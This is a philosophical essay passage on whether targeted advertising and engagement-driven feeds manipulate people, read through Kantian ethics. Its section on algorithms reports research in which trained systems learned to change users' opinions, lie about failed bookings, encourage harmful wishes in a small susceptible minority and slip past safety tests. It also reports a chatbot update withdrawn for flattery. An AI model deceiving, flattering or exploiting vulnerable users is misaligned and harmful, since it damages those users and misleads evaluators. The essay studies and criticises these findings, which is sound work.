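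The low-mood ad clearly fails Kleingeld's test, but the price ad may fail it too. The runner agrees to buy the shoes, but he may never have agreed to let anyone use his search to choose an ad for him. Pallikkathayil's pedestrians pose the same problem, since the man at the window doesn't make his use of them conditional on anything. If every use of a person without her consent is mere use, then most targeted advertising is wrong, and it hardly matters that the low-mood ad exploits a weakness. Someone who objects specifically to exploiting weakness should therefore be wary of relying on this test.

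Failing this test also doesn't show that the platform should not have displayed the ad. Kleingeld discusses a would-be hero who searches parks for unconscious people to revive, only because he wants to be famous. When he revives a jogger, he uses her merely as a means, but reviving her is still permissible. Kleingeld compares him with Kant's shopkeeper, who does the right thing for the wrong reason when he charges children the normal price out of self-interest. Similarly, the platform could have shown the woman the same ad on the same evening because she had searched for skin cream. The objection is to the rule that selects her by her mood, and the platform could still show the ad without that rule.

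### Duties that consent cannot remove

Melissa Fahmy argues that Kant's example of the borrower and the lender has led readers to overestimate the importance of consent. The borrower violates what she calls a consent-sensitive duty, one that the other person can release you from. For example, you may not take my money unless I lend it or give it to you. But other duties are consent-insensitive, and bind you even if the other person consents. Kant denied that we can sell ourselves into slavery or give up our claim to respect, and Fahmy concludes that others wrong us if they enslave us or treat us without respect, even if we agree to it.

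On Fahmy's account, you use someone merely as a means if you use them in a way that violates a duty you owe them, whether or not that duty is sensitive to consent. The man at the window probably violates no duty to the pedestrians. The passer-by who revives the jogger is carrying out a duty to help people who can't make decisions for themselves. Kleingeld denies that the passer-by uses the jogger at all, but Fahmy finds this unconvincing because the jogger's body surely plays a part in his plan.

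Suppose the woman switches on a setting that reads "Use my low moods to choose my ads", and the platform would have respected a refusal on principle. By Kleingeld's test, the platform no longer uses her merely as a means. Fahmy would still ask whether this was something she could permit. An ad that jeered at her appearance might violate a duty of respect even if she had agreed to it. But a plain picture of a jar of cream is not much like ridicule, and it is reasonable to think an adult may choose to see one whenever she likes.

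Fahmy concedes that, on her account, we have to know what the platform owes the woman before we can say that it uses her merely as a means, so we can't use that phrase to discover what it owes her. She derives the duties from the other half of Kant's formula, the command to treat humanity always as an end. Allen Wood goes further and thinks the words "merely as a means" add nothing to the formula. Kleingeld replies that Kant used them to sort his own examples, separating the false borrower from the man who helps nobody. Even if Kleingeld is right, a critic of the low-mood ad needs to explain what respect for a rational agent forbids when nobody has lied to the woman or threatened her.

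### Turning a person's agency against her

Hill finds the start of an explanation in Kant's account of respect, which implies that we should reason with other people instead of manipulating them by non-rational techniques. Mills's remark about causal levers helps explain the difference. A reason can both justify a choice and cause it. Mills's manipulator cares only whether a reason causes the choice he wants. If I argue with you in good faith, I care whether my reasons justify what I want you to do, and I should drop any that turn out to be bad.

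Suppose the platform tests two headlines on users in a low mood, "Contains 5% glycerin" and "Feel like yourself again", and keeps the one that sells more, whether or not it gives them a good reason to buy. The shoe shop may have chosen "Now $60" over "Cushioned sole" in the same way, yet the price is still a good reason for the runner to buy. Indifference to whether a reason is good can't be the whole complaint, or nearly all professional advertising would be manipulation. Mills also says that the manipulator passes off reasons she knows to be bad as good ones. That fits a dishonest ad well, but a picture of the cream, shown at the right moment, barely offers a reason.

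Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is a better fit. He holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, to make her either fail to do what she has reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. She still decides for herself, but her agency is "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself".

A pickpocket can take $30 from the woman without her thinking anything, and more easily if she is asleep. The platform makes its sale only if she looks at the cream, imagines using it and decides that it is worth $30, so it uses her humanity, in Kant's sense, for its own ends. The shop also relies on the runner's decision. But if the critic has the facts right, the platform chooses the moment when the woman decides badly, while the shop gives the runner a fact that helps him decide well.

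So Renzo's argument condemns the low-mood ad only if the extra sales depend on her deciding badly. The platform can also deny that it intended anyone to make a mistake, saying that it only wanted people to buy and would be just as pleased if sad customers chose wisely. This defence is plausible as long as the platform doesn't know why its sales go up. Once its own tests have shown that clear-headed customers with the same needs don't want the cream, it can hardly keep the timing and claim that the poor decisions are a side effect, because the extra sales depend on them. A platform that avoids running the tests is at least careless, but carelessness is not manipulation on Renzo's definition.

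Another possible defence is that an ad has to appear at some moment and users are always in some mood. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence of nudges with the story of a job applicant on a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. He deliberately bumps a rival out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse his doing it on purpose. Similarly, some skin-cream ads will reach unhappy people whatever the platform does, but the platform doesn't have to seek those people out.

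### The exercise prompt

In the exercise prompt, the app exploits the user's mood but leaves her better off. Renzo thinks even a manipulator who helps you reach your own goal imposes an end on you, because he hasn't treated you as an agent free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

Suppose the user told the app in January that she wanted to run three times a week. By March she is bored with running and wondering whether to stop. The app waits for an evening when she feels unattractive and suggests a run, and she goes. The run fits her January goal, but she was reconsidering that goal, and the app used her low mood to settle the question. A friend who reminded her how much she had enjoyed her first run might have wanted the same result, but would have left the decision to her.

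Renzo's argument doesn't cover every message an app sends to someone in a low mood. If a walk would make her feel better, "A walk might cheer you up" gives her a good reason when it applies, and the app would be responding to her mood without exploiting it. If the prompt works because she hates how she looks and will try anything to change it, she may be doing something good for her for a bad reason, which counts as falling short on Renzo's definition. An assessor would need to see the wording of the prompt and ask some users why they acted on it.

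Kleingeld's test is stricter in one way. She says it is wrong to trick an egoist into contributing to a good cause, even if he ought to contribute, so a company couldn't defend its prompt by showing that the user had every reason to agree to it. But she also says that someone who gives CPR purely to save a life isn't using the person she saves. A company whose only end was the user's health could defend itself in the same way. Most fitness app companies also want to keep their subscribers, and if the prompt serves that end too, the company is using the user and should have asked her first.

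### Would Kant forbid appeals to emotion?

None of these tests is about emotion, and an emotional appeal can pass them all. So the worry that Kant's view of reason rules out every appeal to feeling is a weak objection to them.

A charity might show a photograph of a flooded village and ask for $20. People can see what it wants and can refuse. The appeal could still work if the charity added, "We chose this picture because it is upsetting." People can share the charity's end of helping the villagers, and it takes money only from those who agree to give it. The distress people feel is a response to the villagers' need, which is also the reason for giving, so it helps them respond to that reason.

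Now suppose the charity finds out who has recently lost a parent and sends them the same photograph in the week of the funeral, because it has learned that grief makes people careless with money. The photograph is just as emotional as before, but the charity now relies on people's poor judgement, and it probably could not tell them so and still keep their donations.

The political theorist Keith Dowding suggests a stricter rule for democratic persuasion, under which persuaders should not appeal to emotions they don't share. Applied to advertising, it would rule out the cosmetics executive who cares nothing for his customers' feelings, but a Kantian can condemn him without it. It would also rule out a copywriter who has never been bereaved and writes a moving appeal for a hospice.

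### Which right would the ad infringe?

Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, challenges the search for a distinctive wrong in manipulation by tracing the wrong to other rights against interference. In her abstract, reproduced on the German social-science website Soziopolis, she explains that we sometimes call these "autonomy rights", but that they are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. So someone who accepts her view can't simply reply that the woman had a right to make up her own mind without manipulation.

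Gibert's argument relies on cases in which one person worsens another's reasoning and seems to do nothing wrong. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024), an unpublished reply, describes several of them. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters and ties will seem cheap by comparison. A basketball player taunts her opponent about playing safe so that he will take foolish risks. If these people really do nothing wrong, making someone reason badly is not wrong in itself, and Renzo's explanation of what is wrong with the low-mood ad looks doubtful.

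The low-mood ad may well be wrong partly because it infringes the woman's right to privacy, since the platform worked out something intimate that she had not told it, but this doesn't explain her complaint about being targeted when she was low. If she has a right that nobody infer her mood, the platform infringed it before it showed her anything, and would have done so even if it had used the inference to spare her beauty ads that evening. A sales assistant who sees a customer crying learns about her mood without invading her privacy. If he then hurries over with an expensive cream because crying customers don't think straight, she seems to have much the same complaint as the platform's user.

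Property is less promising, because the woman hands over her money herself, for a product the ad describes truthfully. She might own the data the platform used, but then the runner would own his searches too, and the price ad would infringe the same right.

A right to fair dealing fits the case best. Sellers arguably owe it to customers not to take advantage of them when they are temporarily bad at judging a purchase. This duty would also explain what is wrong with getting a drunk man to sign for a car, so we don't have to invent it for online advertising. But the right is very close to a right not to be manipulated in a sale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that Gibert's view will be ad hoc unless we have independent reasons to believe in the rights it relies on, and it is unclear whether we could explain why the car sale is unfair without mentioning how the seller used the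 man's drunkenness.

Parmer makes a similar complaint about one of Gibert's examples. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert suggests that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer replies that Gibert has no general theory of rights against interference, and that any such theory would have to forbid people to mislead each other while permitting them to manipulate each other, which would be difficult.

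Parmer also doubts that Gibert's cases are as innocent as she thinks, and suggests that where manipulation is permissible, the conventions of a competitive activity may explain why. The basketball player's opponent has agreed to play a game in which people taunt each other, and he can taunt her back. A woman looking at her friends' photographs hasn't joined a contest with the platform, though advertisers could try to claim a similar convention because everyone knows that sellers try to sell. The platform can also infer her moods, and she can't respond in kind.

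A Kantian can use Renzo's account to answer Gibert more directly. Suppose the sales assistant doesn't invade the customer's privacy, and she pays a fair price for a cream that works as advertised. The way he made the sale still seems wrong. Renzo can explain this by saying that the assistant used the customer's own ability to make decisions against her. Gibert has to find another right that the assistant violated or say that he did nothing wrong. This doesn't prove that all manipulation is wrong. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case. A critic of the low-mood ad can accept that, since she objects to exploitation and has evidence of it in this case.

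For the low-mood ad, the dispute between Gibert and Renzo may make little practical difference, because a right to fair dealing would rule out much the same conduct that Renzo condemns. The dispute matters more for the exercise prompt. The app sells the user nothing that evening, so fair dealing hardly applies, and she may have willingly given it the information about her mood. Gibert would then have to find another right that the app violated or conclude that it did not wrong her. If the prompt worked by making her ashamed of her body, Renzo would say that the app wronged her, even if the run was very good for her.

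## Assigning responsibility when an algorithm selected the message

In the late-night feed, a program ranked a distressing video first because it predicted that the man would watch it for longer. Nobody at the video company decided to show him distressing videos after midnight. Kantians judge people by their maxims, and the program has none. So a critic must either show that a program can manipulate someone or find people whose maxim covers what the program did.

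If only deliberate targeting can wrong a person, a company could avoid blame by training a model to do what its managers would be ashamed to order. But if every bad effect of a program counts as manipulation by its makers, they would be guilty of manipulation even when they didn't intend the effect.

### Does manipulation require intent?

Some definitions of manipulation describe only the effect on the target, so a ranking program could satisfy them. The problem is that a streak of mud could satisfy them too. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, Jessica Pepp and three co-authors imagine Jane, who is superstitious about stepping on cracks in the pavement. A streak of mud that looks like a crack gives her a false belief and a pointless fear, but it would be odd to say that the mud manipulated her.

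Pepp and colleagues therefore add that something manipulates a person only if its behaviour is partly explained by that behaviour's tendency to influence people in the relevant way. The mud fails this condition because it would look like a crack even if cracks frightened nobody. The feed shows the man distressing videos after midnight because they tend to keep him watching, so it meets the condition. But it would also do so if he were a nurse glad to catch up on the news, so a critic still has to show that the videos influence him through a weakness.

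Susser and colleagues think a manipulator must intend the influence to be hidden, which suggests that the feed does not manipulate the man. Suppose a human editor noticed his habits and, to keep him up, picked the same videos the feed would have picked each night. On this view, only the editor would be manipulating him, though his nights would be identical. The distinction is defensible, since we also distinguish murder from accidental killing. But people can be to blame for accidents, so a company may have done something wrong even if its feed doesn't manipulate anyone.

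Manipulation may not require conscious intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, apparently to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. If Joan is manipulating her relatives, lacking a conscious plan doesn't clear the video company either. However, the ranking program has no motives, unlike Joan, who may be hiding hers from herself.

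Another possibility is that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, as when we say that a crime scene "suggests" a murder. The encyclopedia attributes this answer to Pepp and colleagues, who discuss it but prefer to revise the concept of manipulation so that it doesn't require intent. One practical reason they give is that regulators could then examine what a system does without having to prove what anyone intended.

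Sven Nyholm, in the same collection, thinks technologies can relate to people in a "manipulation-like" way, much as a robot can behave as if it had emotions. He also suggests treating a program as part of a team with the people who design, monitor and update it and decide whether to keep using it. The team can manipulate someone even if the program alone can't. The second suggestion is more useful to a Kantian, because the human members of the team have maxims. What those people knew and were prepared to accept then matters more than what we call the program.

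### How a program can learn to exploit people

Whether the people at the video company should have expected this depends partly on how easily it happens. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies recommenders that use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The paper uses "user tampering" to mean a recommender changing a user's opinions or preferences as part of a strategy to increase long-term engagement.

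In one model, the program uses a record of the user's recent clicks to recommend something and receives a reward if the user responds. Each recommendation may also change the user's opinions. The program cannot observe these opinions, but they affect what the user clicks later. It can therefore increase its total reward by changing them, even though nobody programmed it to take opinions into account.

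An invented example shows when this pays. One strategy shows a man videos he already likes, and he watches for 50 seconds a night. Another shows him alarming news. He watches only 30 seconds of it on each of the first three nights, but it makes him so anxious that he watches 70 seconds every night from then on. The program values a strategy by adding up the viewing it expects:

value = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

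Here *r*₀ is the viewing time tonight, *r*₁ is tomorrow's, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much future viewing counts. If γ is 0.5, the first strategy is worth 100 and the second 70, so the program leaves the man as he is. If γ is 0.9, the first is worth 500 and the second about 592, so the program makes him anxious. An engineer might raise γ for an innocent reason, such as discouraging clickbait that people click once and regret.

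Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a simulation in which a standard learning algorithm recommended political content. It consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations, because later ones matching their new views then succeeded more reliably. The researchers specified how recommendations would affect these users, and the simulation was far smaller than a real platform. The result is good evidence that an algorithm can learn this strategy when it works, but it doesn't establish that any company's recommender has done so.

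The late-night feed is simpler. It predicts how long the man will watch the next video, so it doesn't plan to make him more anxious next week, but it does exploit the state he is already in. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that even a short-sighted system may drift towards longer-term manipulation. Engineers repeatedly retrain and adjust such systems, and if they keep whichever version earns the most, they may select for long-term effects that no single version was trained to produce.

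*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most worrying experiment, in which researchers used feedback to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. In the 128,000 opening situations, users discussed personal problems, tried to book tickets, asked whether to do something risky or raised political questions.

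At first, every simulated user gave feedback that a chatbot could exploit, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When the booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent.

Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users harder to exploit by describing them as independent, and described a minority as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

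Ordinary testing could easily miss this. If a chatbot gives terrible advice to 2% of users, a tester who reads 50 random conversations will find one bad one on average. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing in safety training improved scores on safety tests but did little to change the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead.

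The researchers wrote the weakness into the users' descriptions and arranged for those users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people have this weakness or how clearly their messages reveal it. It does show that a developer who rewards approval alone can end up with a system that treats susceptible people differently, without anyone asking for that.

These are early results, and the effects seen since in real products have been less dramatic. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. X's reply predictor similarly encouraged ragebait. Each company rewarded a response from users and got flattery or ragebait as well. But neither case shows that a system singled out people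 with a particular weakness, as the simulated chatbot did.

### What an assessor could measure

Carroll and colleagues suggest describing manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm, each of which is hard to measure.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. One way to look for incentives is to draw a diagram of causes and effects. In the late-night feed, the choice of video affects the man's state of mind, which affects how long he watches, and the company rewards the feed for watch time. So the feed has an incentive to upset him if upset people watch for longer. It might still not do so, for instance because it had too little data to learn the pattern.

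Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean that we can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, not that it has a mind. One proposed test is whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects. The video company could retrain a copy of the feed on simulated viewers who don't watch distressing videos for any longer at night. If the copy stops choosing those videos after midnight, their effect on viewing explains why the original chose them, as Pepp and colleagues' condition also requires. A system can pass this test without having anything like a human purpose.

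Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking them can be unreliable because people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests. Even the designers may not understand what the system is doing.

To measure harm, a researcher has to compare the man's life with what it would have been without the feed, but it is unclear which alternative to use. He might have used a feed that showed the newest videos first, opened a competitor's app or gone to bed. Carroll and colleagues think it may help to ask people in advance how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. This wouldn't avoid every value judgement. But a Kantian would be interested in the answers even if nobody was harmed, because they are evidence of the ends people have set themselves.

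Carroll and colleagues insist that when they speak of a system's intent, they are not excusing the people who designed it.

### Carelessness and recklessness

Michael Klenk's account of manipulation applies more directly to those people. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk 2021) defines manipulation as careless influence. Someone manipulates you if he aims to get you to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method reveals to you any reasons you may have to do so. A useful test is whether he would have chosen the same method even if it revealed no such reasons.

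The video company wants the man to keep watching, so it ranks videos by predicted watch time. If it considers only watch time, it would presumably have used the same ranking even if the videos gave him no good reason to stay up. A company that also lowers the score of videos that people have asked to see less of is taking at least some interest in whether they have reason to watch.

On Klenk's account, influence can be manipulative even when the target notices it, because her noticing doesn't make anyone behind it more careful. One of his examples is Marianne, a moderate Republican who knows that Twitter shows her emotionally provocative posts and still comes away resentful.

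The main objection is that the account covers too much, including the shoe shop that picks whichever headline sells more shoes. Klenk accepts that much commerce may count as manipulation, but replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. A Kantian who uses his definition must therefore explain separately why the company's carelessness wrongs the man.

It is also doubtful that the program itself can be careless. In 2021, Klenk suggested that machines may have difficulty avoiding manipulation because they can't aim to reveal reasons. In a later chapter, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk is no longer sure whether this would make machines manipulative or mean that they can't be manipulative at all. The second option seems better for a program that only predicts how long someone will watch. We call a driver careless because she could have taken care, which isn't true of her brakes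 when they fail.

Marcia Baron's view fits the company well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that manipulation requires only "a combination of intent and recklessness". The manipulator aims to get someone to do what she wants and is reckless about how. The company intends the man to keep watching, though it never intended to upset him. So the critic has to prove only recklessness, which is much easier than proving a plan to exploit insomniacs.

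Recklessness usually means knowing about a risk and taking it anyway, while negligence means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. If the company never considered what its feed might do to tired people, it may have been negligent. If an engineer raised the risk before launch and her manager told her to go ahead regardless, the manager was reckless.

### The company's maxim

The people who approved the feed might have acted on the maxim "To increase watch time, we will show whatever works, regardless of how it works." Probably nobody wrote this down, but an assessor can infer it from what the company measured, which warnings it ignored and which changes it rejected because they reduced viewing.

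The company could object that this maxim doesn't mention weakness. But suppose a sales manager tells her staff to sell as much as they can and says she doesn't care how. If one of them starts looking for drunk customers, she can't defend herself by saying she never mentioned drunks, because her instruction covered them. The salesman shares the blame, since he could have refused. A ranking model can't refuse or share the blame, so a manager who delegates to one has more reason to check what it does.

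Unlike Kleingeld's festivalgoer, who mistook a man for a bag, the video company can't claim that it didn't realise it was using people. It knows that its feed makes money by holding people's attention, and under this maxim it would do so whether or not they agreed to the method. But it may not know that, for this man, the method relies on his exhaustion.

A better company might act on a different maxim: "We will use watch time to estimate what people find worth watching, and correct it where it misleads us." Both companies could launch feeds with identical code. But if users complained that they couldn't stop watching, the first company would count the extra minutes as a success, while the second would investigate.

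### When ignorance excuses

Kleingeld allows for honest mistakes, so ignorance can excuse the video company if it took reasonable care to find out what its feed was doing. How much care is reasonable depends on how foreseeable the effect was and how hard it would have been to check.

A small company that launched such a feed before anyone had published research on the problem had a fairly good excuse, but by December 2026 that excuse is weak. Kasirzadeh and Evans first described user tampering in 2021, and there have since been public examples of systems going wrong because they were optimised for engagement or approval ratings. These general warnings give the company a reason to test a daytime ranking on some of its late-night viewers, even though they don't show that its own feed exploits tired people.

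A company that checks only the average user has taken some care but perhaps not enough, since the exploited chatbot users were only 2% of users. But it can't investigate every user's life. If it examined late-night viewers as a group, found that most were content, and missed one man who watched videos of car crashes every night because his brother had died in one, it would have a good excuse for not knowing about him.

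Companies also have a reason not to investigate whether their recommenders manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues point out that a company would probably suffer if it published a clear demonstration of such manipulation. If ignorance were always an excuse, the safest policy would be never to study the question. A company that chooses not to find out for this reason is therefore responsible for its ignorance, much as a man who buys a very cheap bicycle and deliberately doesn't ask where it came from is responsible for not knowing it was stolen.

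### After the company finds out

Suppose that in March the company's researchers report that distressing videos keep one group of users watching for an extra 20 minutes after midnight, and that 60% of these users wish the next day that they had stopped. From then on, the people who read the report and leave the feed as it is are making a decision about these users, although this doesn't make the feed's earlier selections deliberate. Their maxim is now something like: "We will keep showing these people distressing videos after midnight because they watch for longer, although most of them wish they had stopped." This is very close to the maxim behind the low-mood ad.

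Executives cannot excuse themselves by saying that they foresee the lost sleep without intending it, because they rely on people's tiredness to get the extra minutes. The similar defence of the low-mood ad fails for the same reason. Suppose engineers offer a change that would remove the effect but reduce total watch time by 1%. If the executives refuse because of the 1%, they are choosing to keep the minutes that come from people's tiredness. They would have a different, and possibly good, reason if they refused because the change would also hide war news from nurses coming off a late shift.

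Responsibility also depends on how long the company takes to act. Researchers make mistakes, and a company may need a few weeks to repeat the study and test a repair. If it is still studying the problem a year later and has changed nothing, it has in effect adopted the maxim. Responsibility will vary within the company too. The researcher who reported the effect has done her part, unlike the executive who told her to stop collecting the data.

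### Manipulated by nobody

Suppose the company took every reasonable precaution and the feed still keeps the man up. In his later chapter, Klenk argues that someone can be manipulated without anyone manipulating them. He proposes that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way.

Klenk uses the phrase "in the right way" to exclude cases like one he takes from David Enoch. A kidnapper locks a woman in a cellar that contains a piano, and she comes to love playing it. An injustice is part of how she came to love it, but nobody would say that her love was manipulated. Klenk also thinks an injustice doesn't need a culprit. He cites Miranda Fricker's work on people who can't make sense of their own experience because their society lacks the concepts, as when women in the 1970s had no shared way to talk about sexual harassment. If injustices can exist without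 anyone intending them, a program without intentions can contribute to one.

To apply this to the late-night feed, we have to say which injustice explains the man's viewing. If the company was careless, its carelessness may be the injustice, and Klenk's two accounts support each other. Otherwise, we need to identify another injustice. Klenk suggests that recommenders can violate an entitlement to truth, but the distressing videos may all be accurate. The injustice could instead be the violation of a right not to have one's exhaustion exploited, but whether anyone has violated such a right is what is in dispute.

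The proposal also seems too broad. Klenk discusses underpasses so low that some residents cannot reach a public beach, and concludes that the city's architecture manipulates them. It would be more natural to say that the architecture excludes them.

Klenk accepts that his view can leave a manipulated person with nobody to blame, and he thinks we should concentrate on preventing such cases. That is sensible advice for engineers, but the Kantian critic needs more. She concludes that the platform *wrongs* the man, which requires that somebody treated him badly. If the company took all reasonable care, he has so far been unlucky but not wronged. He has a complaint against it once he writes to say that he can't stop watching and wants help, and the company does nothing because he is one of its best customers.

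## Asking whether the person accepts, or would accept, being influenced this way

The woman who bought the skin cream may like it and buy another tube every month. If she learns that the platform first showed her the ad because she seemed to feel unattractive, she may shrug, which makes it awkward for a critic to insist that the platform wronged her. But she may also be furious, or shrug only because years of such advertising have led her to expect nothing better. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about how much a buyer's acceptance counts, and whether she has to accept only the desire or also the way she acquired it.

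### Approving of a desire that an ad created

In 1982 Robert Arrington defended advertising using Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, and a second-order desire is a desire about which first-order desires to have. Someone who craves a cigarette and wishes she didn't has a second-order desire that opposes her craving. Arrington thought that a desire is autonomous if the person endorses it through a second-order desire, even if an ad created it. As evidence that people endorse most such desires, he said that he often bought the same product again "without regret or remorse" (quoted in Aylsworth 2022, *Autonomy and Manipulation*).

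Repeat purchases prove little, since smokers also keep buying the same product. But Arrington is right that a desire can be a person's own even if it came from outside. If a woman loves jazz because her brother kept playing it, we still consider that love her own.

Roger Crisp replied in 1987 that Arrington had overlooked another second-order desire, the strong desire many of us have not to be manipulated without our knowledge. The woman may be glad that she wants the cream and still object to how she came to want it, so her second-order desires conflict over her desire for the cream.

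Crisp also rejected Arrington's view that an advertiser controls a buyer only by ensuring that every necessary condition of the purchase is met. He imagined an evil genius who uses mind control to make someone dance a jig, relying on a desire the dancer already has. The genius clearly manipulates the dancer, though he didn't create that desire. So a platform can't excuse itself by pointing out that it didn't cause the woman's low mood but only found it.

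However, Crisp qualified his objection by writing that people want others not to manipulate them unawares "and for no good reason". He also accepted that a theatre audience may consent to a skilful actor working on its emotions. So the woman's objection depends on whether she would think the platform had a good reason. Most people would probably not consider it a good reason that they buy more when they're sad.

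Richard Lippke raised a problem for both sides. He thought advertising encourages people to accept a way of life built around consumption, as well as particular products. If the woman has learned from a thousand earlier ads that a bad evening calls for a purchase, we should expect her to approve of wanting the cream. Her approval is then partly a product of advertising, so it can't show that advertising left her autonomy intact.

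Andrew Sneddon similarly complained that advertising makes people less open to other ways of living. Anne Cunningham objected that, by his reasoning, almost any system of belief, including Catholicism, would undermine autonomy. Her objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that autonomous people must constantly question their deepest commitments. But as Aylsworth points out, Sneddon may require only that people be *able* to question them. A Catholic who stays in the Church but could leave has that ability, and so does a shopper who can imagine doing something other than shopping on a bad evening.

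### Whether Kant's standard is too high

In *Irrational Advertising and Moral Autonomy*, Villarán (2017) thinks that everyone in this debate used the wrong idea of autonomy. By the standard of moral autonomy, any action done from desire is heteronomous, even if a second-order desire endorses it, so Kant would count what Arrington called autonomy as heteronomy.

Villarán applies this to what he calls irrational advertising, which plays on a vulnerability without deceiving anyone. Many such ads arbitrarily link a product to something people already want, as when an ad for body spray promises sex. He thinks their shared message is that we should obey our inclinations, as in Sprite's slogan "Obey your thirst". Some ads go further and make light of wrongdoing, such as a 2013 Reebok ad that read "Cheat on your girlfriend, not on your workout."

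He admits that nobody can prove that these ads weaken people's moral autonomy, but he thinks it likely. He points out that companies spend more than 500 billion dollars a year on advertising, that an adult may come across some 600 ads a day, and that we live in materialistic times. This evidence is weak. The spending suggests that ads sell things, but someone can buy what they advertise and still act morally, for example by keeping her promises.

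Crisp briefly considered Kant's conception of autonomy and dismissed it as too demanding. He understood Kant to require an agent "entirely external to the causal nexus" of the ordinary world, and doubted that any action could meet this standard. Villarán answers with Michael Sandel's explanation that Kant thinks we have to see ourselves from two standpoints. A scientist can describe the causes of everything I do, but when I am deciding what to do, I have to regard myself as able to act on reasons. On this reading, Kant doesn't require anyone to escape causation, so Crisp's objection fails in the form he gave it.

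The better complaint is that Kant's standard measures the wrong thing, since it counts against the price ad too. Villarán wants advertisers to use good arguments with clear terms and true premises, but even a good argument for buying shoes appeals to what the runner happens to want. Villarán could reply that the price ad merely serves an inclination, while "Obey your thirst" urges people to let inclination rule them. That distinction is fair, but it wouldn't condemn the low-mood ad if that ad shows only a jar of cream and a price.

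Aylsworth replies to him that heteronomous actions can still conform to duty. If a charity's photographs of starving children move someone to give money out of sympathy, she doesn't act from duty, but she does what a duty of beneficence requires. Acting on a feeling an ad has aroused therefore need not be wrong, though it doesn't follow that the charity may arouse the feeling by any means it likes.

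Villarán also says that manipulative advertising treats humanity merely as a means. Aylsworth answers that it needn't if the ad respects people's capacity to set their own ends, and says he would fall back on Crisp's point about high standards if Kantians were still unsatisfied. He shouldn't rely on that fallback, because the Formula of Humanity governs how the advertiser treats the buyer and doesn't require the buyer to act from duty. A critic can give up moral autonomy as a standard for shoppers and still object that advertisers treat them merely as a means. Aylsworth's defence therefore depends on whether an advertiser can manipulate someone while respecting her ends.

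### Accepting how the desire arose

To show that this is possible, Aylsworth adopts John Christman's historical account of autonomy, in which whether a desire is autonomous depends on how it developed as well as on whether the person now approves of it. Christman gives three conditions for an autonomous desire.

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
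2. Her lack of resistance did not depend on anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Aylsworth tests this on two invented social media users. Maya's sites have built a psychological profile of her and show her news and ads that play on her unconscious fears, so she buys things she doesn't need. Ricardo's favourite site asks him what kind of news he would like. He says that above all he wants a wide range of viewpoints, but he keeps reading the same few partisan outlets. The site infers that he unconsciously wants to be sexually attractive, so it shows him ads that subtly suggest that well-read people are attractive. He starts to read more widely, and when anyone asks him why, he says he enjoys it.

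The site has manipulated Ricardo through a desire he isn't aware of, so Crisp's view seems to condemn this as firmly as what happened to Maya. Aylsworth thinks the cases may differ. Maya would reject her desires if she learned how they arose, but Ricardo might not, because the site was helping him towards something he had asked for. Aylsworth compares him to Samantha, who goes to a hypnotist after trying everything else to give up smoking. If the hypnotist succeeds by using one of her unconscious fears, it would be strange to say that he has undermined her autonomy.

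Aylsworth claims only that Ricardo *could* be autonomous, and accepts that Ricardo might be appalled. Aylsworth also thinks that the great majority of manipulative advertising today fails his test, because people don't generally want companies to plant desires in them for profit.

But Ricardo is less like Samantha than he first appears. She chose the hypnotist and agreed to hypnosis, so she accepted both a goal and a method. Ricardo named a goal on a questionnaire and said nothing about methods. If I ask a friend to help me read more, I haven't agreed to let him persuade me that it will make women like me. The site's owners might reply that asking would have ruined the method, which works only if Ricardo doesn't notice it. But Samantha can agree to hypnosis without knowing which fear the hypnotist will use. Similarly, the owners could have asked Ricardo in general terms whether they might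 use methods he wouldn't notice, and not used them if he said no.

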